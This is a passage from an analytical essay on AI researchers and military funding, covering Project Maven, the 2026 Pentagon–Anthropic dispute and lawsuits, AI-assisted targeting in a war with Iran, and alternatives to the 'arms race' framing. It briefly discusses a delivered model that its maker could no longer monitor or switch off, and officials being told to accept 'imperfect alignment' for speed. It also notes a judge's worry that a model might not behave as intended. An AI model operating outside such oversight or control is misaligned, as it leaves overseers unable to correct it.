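Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, AI researchers in Montreal, think their colleagues should avoid military money where they can. They borrow the scholar Michael Rothberg's idea of an "implicated subject", a person who contributes to a harmful system, or benefits from it, without controlling it or doing the harm directly. On this view, researchers whose methods end up in weapons share some responsibility even if they never worked on a weapon. Their advice covers basic research too, because military grants bring universities and armed forces closer together and make it easier for people and knowledge to pass between them. As alternatives they suggest civilian government grants, charitable foundations, professional societies, carefully chosen companies and crowdfunding.

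They accept that some people can't refuse. A professor with a permanent post has influence over grants and partnerships, while a junior researcher may have little choice, and foreign students may run extra risks if they protest. They advise anyone who has to take military money to examine how it serves military aims, and even to look for collective ways to sabotage those aims. Sabotage would be hard to reconcile with an honest grant application. Their account of junior researchers' position is plausible and comes closest here to describing researchers being "pushed", but they cite no academics who lost grants or jobs for refusing.

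*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that civilian and military AI are so similar that governments may start restricting open research as a security matter. It warns of secret funding, bans on publication, limits on researchers' travel, and defence laboratories absorbing university programmes without giving the scientists a clear way out. Export controls on AI hardware already exist, but much of the rest is a forecast. Military funding and open research can coexist up to a point. At Carnegie Mellon, researchers must normally be free to publish what the Pentagon pays for, although the university allows restricted work in semi-independent units and, by exception, in academic departments.

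Refusing a grant would not protect anyone from such restrictions, since a government could also limit what civilian researchers publish. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, one of whom works at the US Army War College, want AI researchers to help write the rules for military AI. They propose closer oversight of any weapon system that relies on machine learning and contributes to decisions about using force, even if a human approves those decisions. Researchers know how such systems fail. For example, a program trained to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. An academic could give this kind of advice and still decline to build the weapon. It is less clear whether officers would listen to people who refuse to work with them on anything else.

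The best-known reply to researchers who refuse military funding is that defence money has paid for much useful civilian science. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen credits DARPA with funding much of the early research behind the internet. DARPA also paid for MOSIS, a service that let students design a computer chip, send the design over a network, and receive a working chip within weeks. Industry would not have done this, and many people who later had civilian careers learned their trade this way.

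This is a strong reply to the claim that military money corrupts whatever it touches, but a weaker argument that science needs such money. Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI. By the late 1980s the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, had taken the lead in government support for computer networks. A civilian agency could perhaps have paid for speech recognition and chip-making too, but it is much more doubtful that Congress would have given it a billion dollars to do so in 1983, when Reagan was expanding the defence budget.

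Civilian benefits also don't remove the moral objection of researchers who refuse military grants. DARPA's support for speech recognition helped produce dictation software with a 30,000-word vocabulary. By the end of the 1980s, DARPA was also funding WHISPER, a project meant to use the same technology to analyse intercepted telephone calls and radio messages.

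## How AI companies and their staff came to do military work

A professor has to apply for military money, but an engineer at a technology company can end up doing military work because a manager signed a contract. This happened at Google in 2017, and the staff stopped it. By July 2025, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had Pentagon contracts. In 2026, the government tried to bar every defence contractor from dealing with Anthropic after Anthropic refused to allow two military uses of its models.

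### Project Maven and Google's pledge

Project Maven's first task was to sort through drone video, because the Pentagon had far more footage than its analysts could watch. Google supplied image-recognition software that picked out vehicles and other objects. The initial contract was small, but managers expected it to grow to as much as $250 million a year, according to internal emails that The Intercept published in 2018.

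Google told its staff that the software would not operate drones or launch weapons. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of them replied in a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the military could easily use it to do so once Google delivered it. They wrote, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They also rejected the argument that similar work by Microsoft and Amazon justified Google's. About a dozen people resigned.

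In June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract. Pichai then published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. He said Google would still work with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training and veterans' health care, so the pledge was narrower than the staff had asked for. In October the company also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

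Google could afford to refuse because it earned most of its money from advertising, and it had more reason to worry about losing engineers than about losing the Pentagon as a customer. Officials later used the rivalry with China to criticise the company. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the highest-ranking American officer, told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. But Google kept its pledge for almost six more years, so such criticism was evidently not enough to change its policy.

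### The rules loosen

Three companies relaxed their rules on military use within about a year.

| Date | Company | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept one on developing weapons | Some national-security work fits its mission |
| November 2024 | Meta | Let American defence agencies and contractors use its Llama models | American open models should beat China's |
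| February 2025 | Google | Dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance | Democracies should lead in a global competition |

OpenAI's example of acceptable work was helping DARPA to protect important software from hackers, a project that would make sense even without an arms race. By December 2024, however, the company had agreed with Anduril, a weapons maker, to develop defences against drones. In their announcement, the two companies referred to an "accelerating race between the United States and China".

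Rivalry was part of Meta's explanation from the start. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, wrote that it was in the democratic world's interest for American open models to "excel and succeed over models from China and elsewhere". Meta also had a more immediate reason to show its loyalty, because Reuters had reported three days earlier that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model.

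James Manyika and Demis Hassabis of Google wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that "democracies should lead in AI development", without naming China.

These statements support the claim that the arms-race framing entered company policy, but they are weak evidence that it caused the changes. Each change also opened a market, and a company that wants government customers has good reason to describe its decision as patriotic. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also made military work more respectable. OpenAI's case is the most informative because the company loosened its rule before it adopted the language of a race.

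By 2024 Google's staff had less influence than in 2018. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying that they had disrupted its offices. In May nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, Time later reported, but Google did not end them. The dismissals are clearer evidence of pressure on individuals than anything in the companies' policy statements, though the pressure came from an employer and the contract had nothing to do with China.

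### The contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Doug Matty, who ran the office, said that adopting AI would help the department "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries".

The contracts were worth at most $800 million in total, about 0.1 percent of the $650 billion that four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026. The companies that took the contracts may have hoped for bigger ones later, or for influence in Washington, but the money on offer in 2025 was too little to force any of them into military work.

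Anthropic had gone further into national-security work than most AI companies. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company had also built Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, and obtained a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

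Google returned to military AI on a much larger scale than Maven. Arroyo (2025) reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that the Pentagon had launched the GenAI.mil service with Google's Gemini model. Staff could immediately use it for tasks such as research and writing documents.

### The January 2026 strategy memo

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed the department's AI strategy on 9 January 2026 as one of three coordinated memos. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) notes that he followed them with a speech three days later. In the speech, which Lokmat Times quotes, he said that America's adversaries were "running a wartime arms race" while America ran "a peacetime science fair".

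Hegseth justified much of the Department of War memo by appealing to a race, though the words "In the AI arms race" introduce only a rule about modular software. He wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He also told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, so he was telling them to accept some unintended behaviour for the sake of speed.

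He ordered work on seven projects, each with one leader who would answer for it.

| Project | Aim |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations of combat against enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
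| Project Grant | Make deterrence more active and its results easier to interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Give the leading models to three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

Each project was to show a first result within six months. A new "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement not set by law, including rules on testing. Officers who planned exercises without a meaningful role for AI risked a review of their funding. Hegseth also told the armed services to use special hiring and pay powers to attract AI specialists, which is an inducement to do military work rather than a penalty for refusing it.

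Suppliers would have to deliver new models within 30 days of their public release and document their systems well enough for another company to connect to them or replace a part. Hegseth also wanted models without usage rules that might limit lawful military applications, which was the most important demand for the dispute that followed. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

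The arms race explains the 30-day rule better than it explains the "any lawful use" clause. Hegseth justified the clause in a paragraph against "utopian idealism" and "social ideology", and the Pentagon had already demanded the same term from Anthropic in autumn 2025. An army with no rival might also object to a supplier limiting how it used the software.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the Pentagon missed Hegseth's July deadline for the first demonstrations and said nothing about how the projects were going. President Trump repeated the one-month rule for new models in a June memorandum. He also called for AI to be reliable and controllable, but named no office to ensure this and provided no money for it.

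### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic did not object to military work in general. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had proposed an "entente strategy" in which democracies would use AI to gain military superiority. The rules for the Pentagon allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to help with offensive cyber operations. During the negotiations Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

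Amodei opposed autonomous warfare mainly on grounds of reliability, telling the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do such work dependably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, so a use could be lawful and still do harm. For example, an analyst might use Claude to combine scattered records and learn far more about an American than intended.

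The two bans were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. In its ordinary commercial service, the company trains Claude to avoid harmful requests, monitors use and can sometimes intervene. But once it had delivered Claude Gov, it could not see the Pentagon's requests, change the model or switch it off.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, still saw them as a serious constraint. He said in court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If a commander had to do that during an attack, the delay could lead to deaths. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

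On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and stop the Pentagon's partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The threats implied both that Claude was a danger to the armed forces and that the armed forces could not do without it.

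Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company.

Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Neither man mentioned China or a race in his announcement. Their stated grievance was about who decides how the military uses AI, which the two sides had been negotiating for months.

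Anthropic stood to lose much more by refusing than the contract was worth. The two-year agreement was worth up to $200 million, or at most $100 million a year on average. The company feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because so many of its customers also worked for the government. More than a hundred customers contacted it to express fear or doubt. But Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported a surge in consumer downloads of Claude, so refusing also won the company some customers.

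### The order to contractors and its reversal

Hegseth's formal decision of 3 March was narrower than his announcement. It excluded Anthropic from supplying national-security systems, directly or through another company. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days. According to CBS News, these included systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work by the same deadline.

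The order soon reached companies that had taken no part in the negotiations with Anthropic. In April 2026, General Atomics, which makes the Reaper drone, told its suppliers to comply and be ready to confirm that they had (*GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic*, 2026). An engineer at a small parts maker could therefore lose a useful tool because of a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance.

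Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that in July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September. The department as a whole was aiming for the end of September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) describes a letter warning large contractors that they could lose all their business with the Pentagon if they did not comply. Within a month, the same companies were told they could ignore the instruction for now.

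Officials at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American military networks, meanwhile argued that finding weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model. The agency kept its access despite the ban. Tests were also under way to see whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. ChinaTechNews quotes a recently departed senior official who thought stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament".

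That is an arms-race argument, and it favoured the company that had refused the Pentagon's terms. Officials who believe they are in a race have a reason to force a reluctant supplier to cooperate, but also a reason to keep its product.

The Pentagon continued its own move away from Claude after the reversal for contractors. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was about to transfer all its classified AI work to other companies' models. It had prepared for this in May by raising the number of AI companies approved for its most secret networks from one to eight. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had many other suppliers.

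### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion under the other law. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic, as quoted by Fox News, against interfering with the Pentagon's choice of AI during a war. Anthropic was then shut out of Pentagon contracts but could still work for other agencies, MeriTalk explained.

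Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public. The law that Hegseth used in the case before her covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin doubted that this was the real reason, partly because Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal decision, to say they were "very close" to a deal. Stanciuc (2026), in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*, reported that the government planned to appeal.

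On 25 September the court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one. Its case concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the May hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Anthropic had raised much the same concern in arguing that Claude should not control weapons.

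Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, which is compatible with the Washington court's decision to let it exclude Claude from its systems. The two courts disagree about whether the government had a good reason to treat Anthropic as a security risk. Lin also struck down the much wider ban, which had covered civilian agencies and contractors' private business.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* that 17 former officials from both parties supported the request. Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that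 the full court would probably take the case up, because it had reversed similar rulings before. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its systems.

The best argument for the Pentagon comes from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. AFPI accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says that a company can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but they have no such power over Amodei. This argument does not depend on the Pentagon's claims about sabotage.

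That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. It does not justify banning other companies from dealing with Anthropic. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public, former military leaders and officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, called the designation a "category error" because the power was meant for companies under the influence of Beijing or Moscow.

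Among the cases that bear on the claim about researchers, this is the clearest example of a company losing work because it limited military uses. The government harmed the company mostly through its power as a customer and its legal powers. The arms-race framing probably made officials less patient with limits of any kind, since Hegseth had told them to treat delay as the greater danger. But the demand for unrestricted use predated his memo, and he and Trump defended it as a matter of who commands the armed forces.

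### AI in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced the ban. American forces were still using Claude, as the six-month transition allowed. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it through Palantir's Maven Smart System, the successor to the project Google had left, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This was more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, about 340 a day.

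The American military confirmed that it had used "advanced AI tools" and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News. It is less clear how much those humans could check. Kane and Chaudhry warn that people tend to defer to a system that presents precise coordinates and a ranking that looks certain, and an officer with a thousand targets to approve in a day has little time to question any of them.

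The worst known case is a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so nobody outside could say whether the decisive error came from a person, a database or a model.

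The war weakens the idea that Anthropic's two limits had crippled the armed forces. The Pentagon fought its most AI-dependent campaign so far with a model whose supplier still prohibited autonomous warfare. The campaign also shows how little those limits covered, since a company can forbid its AI to kill without human approval and still let it help choose a thousand targets in a day.

### What the staff think

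The staff of AI companies have never been united against military work. For a report published in 2020, Aiken, Kagan and Page of Georgetown's CSET surveyed AI professionals in American industry about projects funded by the Pentagon. Most were positive or neutral about working on them, and they were more willing when the purpose was humanitarian. The title came from two of the answers: *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*

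In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They were overwhelmingly opposed to working on lethal autonomous weapons but much less opposed to other military uses, especially logistics. Anthropic's position in 2026 was therefore close to what many researchers had believed before the arms-race framing became official policy. The survey predates ChatGPT and the full-scale war in Ukraine, so it is a poor guide to how many researchers hold these views now.

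Employees of rival companies supported Anthropic in 2026, although their employers stood to gain its contracts. As Hegseth's deadline approached, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff that later leaked.

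In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people from major AI companies wrote that the government's actions would "chill" professional debate about AI's risks. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief in Washington. Those who signed were evidently not too frightened to speak under their own names, though the brief can't show how many colleagues decided against signing.

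None of this had the effect of the 2018 protest. Google's staff were then protesting one small contract that the company could easily drop. By 2026, a company that refused had seen what the government might do to the rest of its business, and several competitors were ready to replace it. A walkout at one company would have helped another unless staff at all of them acted together, as the open letter recognized.

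The race with China came up most directly when staff asked to slow AI development as a whole. ChinaTechNews reports that more than 1,300 AI workers called for the United States to slow AI development in 2026, and that people inside and outside the Trump administration answered, "What about China?" They feared losing a lead that they put at about six months. They were using the arms-race framing to answer a broad request. An engineer who only wants to keep a model from firing weapons on its own can respond as Amodei did to the Pentagon, by saying that the model is not yet reliable enough to do it.

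## Other ways of describing AI development

The arms-race framing makes it hard to answer the question "What about China?", because any pause seems to help the other side. Some critics have therefore tried to describe AI development in other terms, such as a common project or the gradual spread of a useful technology, so that governments can have goals other than coming first.

To do what these critics hope, a new description must meet three tests. It must portray the existing rivalry accurately, because officials who deal with China every day will ignore one that doesn't. It must reduce the pressure to build military applications, which even an accurate description may fail to do. And it must be difficult to use as an argument for more weapons.

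### A shared project

In their 2018 paper, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh briefly explored how to frame the rush to develop powerful AI so as to "foster collaboration and responsible progress". In his 2019 talk slides, *AGI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh presented AGI as a venture in which the whole world could cooperate and share the benefits. He also listed existing competition for researchers, markets and military applications.

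If AI is a shared project, the obvious policies are joint research, shared data and an agreed way of dividing the gains. Pascal and Hwang warned in 2019 that the arms-race view hinders such work by making Americans much less willing to share data and software, even for problems like climate change and disaster relief. But the shared-project description fits what could happen better than what is happening. American companies have since pulled back from sharing their most advanced research, and officials in Washington or Beijing could reasonably question who the partners are.

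The best evidence of a shared project comes from outside the two countries. In *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026), Turobov reports that he and his colleagues at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO, the African Union and the G20. The bodies wanted much the same things, such as accountability for algorithmic decisions, data protection, help for workers, and AI for health and climate, although the researchers had expected to find rival blocs. The bodies differed in their methods. For example, APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, wants people to have the final say over decisions made with AI, while ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them. Turobov calls such rules "functionally equivalent". He thinks governments could cooperate without waiting for a grand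 treaty, by accepting each other's methods and starting with shared problems such as pandemics and floods.

The rules may differ more than he suggests. A woman who learns that a computer refused her a loan can't contest the refusal unless another rule lets her. The documents show that many governments want similar things from civilian AI, but those governments can also buy military AI. NATO has a review board for AI ethics and also speaks of "fierce competition" with China.

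Verity Harding, formerly DeepMind's first global head of policy, directs the Cambridge project that published the anthology *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* in June 2026. According to Computer Weekly, she wants policymakers to compare AI development to the Space Race, in which diplomacy turned a dangerous rivalry into a system of rules. The main agreement was the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which declared space the "province of all mankind". The Strategist's *Collaboration, not competition, should shape AI governance* points out that the Space Race had clear milestones and an end, which AI development lacks.

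A bigger problem with the space race comparison, for anyone who wants less military work, is that the space race was tied to weapons development. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket it had developed to carry nuclear warheads, and both it and the United States kept building missiles while they competed to reach the Moon. The Outer Space Treaty usefully banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but it did not restrict ground-based missiles.

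AI companies used to describe AI development as a shared project, but they have largely stopped. Grace Werner recalls in Palladium that the leading laboratories used to talk about benefits for all humanity, and that Sam Altman was once the foremost proponent of this view. By 2024 he was describing a contest between nations, in a newspaper article that also called for massive investment in infrastructure. Werner opposes such rhetoric but calls it "essentially the only effective contemporary strategy" for getting both parties to support public spending. That is too strong, since Congress funds medical research every year without a foreign rival. But the shared project does lack a deadline and an opponent, and in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment an appeal to common humanity had little effect on readers.

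An offer to share AI's benefits can also be part of a plan to win the AI race. Dario Amodei's "entente" strategy, for example, combines such an offer with the pursuit of military superiority.

### A shared danger

In TIME in 2023, Katja Grace compared AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and that it would be better to sprint first because they would surely be more careful than Bob. As in an arms race, the people want the same thing and don't trust each other. But running because a rival runs, as one would in an arms race, makes it more likely that everyone falls through the ice.

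Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, both of the Carnegie Endowment, expressed a similar idea in the title of an essay that year, "AI Is Winning the AI Race". This view naturally leads to the policies Grace lists: talking to the other side, making commitments that others can check, and pressing governments for rules and agreements. Greminger (2026), who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, goes further in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, a response to President Trump's remark that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period".

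Grace also asks whose race it is. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it can matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame or money. She argues that talk of an arms race helps them present pursuing their own interests as necessary.

Whether the description is true depends on how hard advanced AI will be to control. Nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers Grace surveyed in 2022 saw at least a 10 percent chance that highly intelligent machines would have an extremely bad effect, such as human extinction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts saw a 50 percent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and notes that the expected date has moved closer quickly since then.

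The thin-ice description applies to the most capable general systems, but most military AI is not among them. A program that guides a drone to a tank may be entirely under its owner's control and endanger only the people in the tank. The United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence and still buy such drones, so the description offers little help to a researcher under pressure to work on targeting.

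Fear of a technology can also start a race to build it. The essay *Are you really in a race?* tells the story of Leo Szilárd, a physicist who understood the danger of an atomic bomb earlier than almost anyone. He pressed the American government to work on one because he feared that Germany would build it first. Similarly, someone who accepts everything Grace says about the ice can conclude that the most careful country should go first. In surveys, people who see more risk in AI are slightly more favourable to its military use, which gives this worry some support.

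Opponents of arms control dispute the idea that AI is a shared danger. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) treats AI mainly as something that could greatly amplify a state's power. Its publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, has argued that China strongly favours international controls on AI because it "intends to cheat". No Chinese action could refute this claim as it stands, because China would look hostile if it refused to negotiate and deceptive if it offered to. The worry behind the claim is still reasonable, because neither China nor the United States can see into the other's data centres.

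### The spread of AI through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that in past industrial revolutions the lasting advantage went to the country that spread new technology most widely through its economy, a process he calls diffusion. That country was not always the one that led in inventing the technology. If he is right, a government should worry less about who has the best model and more about whether ordinary engineers, firms and public offices know how to use a good one.

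The idea appeals to countries that can't build the largest models. In *Time to Reset*, a talk at the *Financial Times*, Lawrence (2026) said that Britain's task was diffusion, "not a bronze in someone else's sprint". In his view, a country that hosts a leading AI laboratory but can't spread the technology captures almost none of its value.

Describing AI development as diffusion fits the facts well. It matches the stated aims of Chinese planners and doesn't assume that the United States and China are friends. But people have readily turned diffusion back into a race. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) does so in its title, and it makes an exception for some military uses, where a model may have to be milliseconds faster than the enemy's. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that the United States must spread its technology abroad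 or China will build the foundations of "a future AI-infused world".

Diffusion happens in armed forces too, as when Pete Hegseth ordered that Pentagon staff be given the leading AI models. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre called the military rivalry between the two countries an "adoption competition", which is probably more accurate than "arms race". An officer who agreed with him would still want the armed forces to adopt AI as fast as the other side's, and would need engineers to help.

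Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI with electricity and the internet in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI's effects to take decades because organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from it. They think people can keep AI under control as a tool, and they want policies that make society better at withstanding accidents and misuse.

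In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle recalls that electricity took decades to raise productivity and that its most important use was arguably the washing machine. She also argues that countries other than the United States and China gain little from choosing a side. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured items consists of components, so no country's AI is wholly its own. She advises governments to identify the foreign suppliers they could not do without, support open models, use public purchasing to help domestic firms, and enforce competition law against the largest companies.

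That is sensible advice for Britain or Vietnam whether or not superintelligence is coming. Coyle's dismissal of superintelligence next year as "fanciful" is much riskier, given how fast experts have been shortening their estimates of when it will arrive. The idea that adoption takes decades also fits war poorly, since Project Maven went from sorting drone video to ranking targets in Iran in less than nine years.

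Calling AI a normal technology removes one argument for a military crash programme, because nobody expects a normal technology to give its owner permanent dominance. But armies have bought normal technologies such as lorries, radios and aeroplanes in enormous numbers. Generals who think of AI this way may see no need for special rules on buying it, and scientists who agree may see nothing unusual in supplying it.

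### An innovation race

Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the AI arms race"), propose the term "geopolitical innovation race", which keeps the idea of competition but drops the reference to arms. They use it to mean a contest for technological leadership between networks of companies, states and research institutes that also work with one another. They add "geopolitical" because they find the economists' term "innovation race" too narrow.

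Schmid and her co-authors drew on a study of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. The papers alternate between describing another country's gain as a loss and describing cooperation as good for everyone. In them, governments present themselves as coordinating networks of others rather than acting alone, and they leave the term AI open to interpretation. A Chinese text mentions AI weapons such as "killer bees", but most of the papers treat AI as a key technology with broad effects on society and the economy. Schmid and her co-authors conclude that politicians should drop the arms-race metaphor, describe problems in a less nationalist way, and strengthen international standards and regulation.

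This is a fair reading of official documents, though the ones they quote date from 2017 to 2021. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) compared the official narratives of the same three powers and found that they pointed to an intensifying race between the United States and China, with the EU more of a bystander. The new phrase also obscures some real weapons, including those in the overlapping military competitions that *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* describes.

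The larger weakness is the word "race". Schmid and colleagues write that the race metaphor helps entrench the habit of treating innovation as geopolitics, but their own term, "innovation race", keeps the metaphor. The term may be less useful to generals, but it suits opponents of regulation well. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz's call to outrace China in innovation, which he made in arguing against European-style rules.

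Other writers have tried to drop the race metaphor altogether. A contributor to the Lowy Institute who doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage prefers to say that the United States and China need to "win the AI future". This phrase no longer suggests a finish line, but it still implies a winner. *The Bitter Lessons* compares the two countries to ships bound for a place that nobody has seen, which may turn out to be a new continent. The comparison conveys how little anyone knows about where AI is going, but it also recalls the European ships that reached the Americas, which carried guns and whose captains claimed what they found for their kings.

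### Public benefit and peace

Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, the special envoys for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, reject the race framing entirely. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's summary of their essay for the anthology, they call for AI policy to focus on real-world outcomes and public benefit. A minister who followed this approach would care more about whether a new system shortened hospital waiting lists than whether it beat a Chinese model on a test.

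Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur who sits in the House of Lords, also thinks that trying to win the AI race distracts governments from building institutions and safeguards. Her example is aviation, where engineers and regulators test and review every new tool, and flying has become statistically the safest way to travel. Aviation is a good example because airlines and aircraft makers compete hard. It works less well for armed forces, as the crashes of the Osprey military aircraft showed.

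"Public benefit" describes what AI should be for but has little to do with the rivalry, so people who believe in the race can agree with it and keep racing. At the Paris summit, dozens of governments and companies promised to make AI open, sustainable and useful for the "public interest", but experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* saw a clear tension between such aims and the direction AI was taking. Kak and Myers West warned from the summit that the "false urgency" of the arms race was about to eclipse the summit's public-interest vision (*Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*). Even the summit's secretary general, Chloé Goupille, kept the word "race" in *A Race for AI*, an essay she wrote with the French diplomat Barichard about which race people mean.

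The phrase is also broad enough to cover military work. National defence is economists' standard example of a public good, and a defence minister can describe a new targeting system as a benefit to the public without misusing the term.

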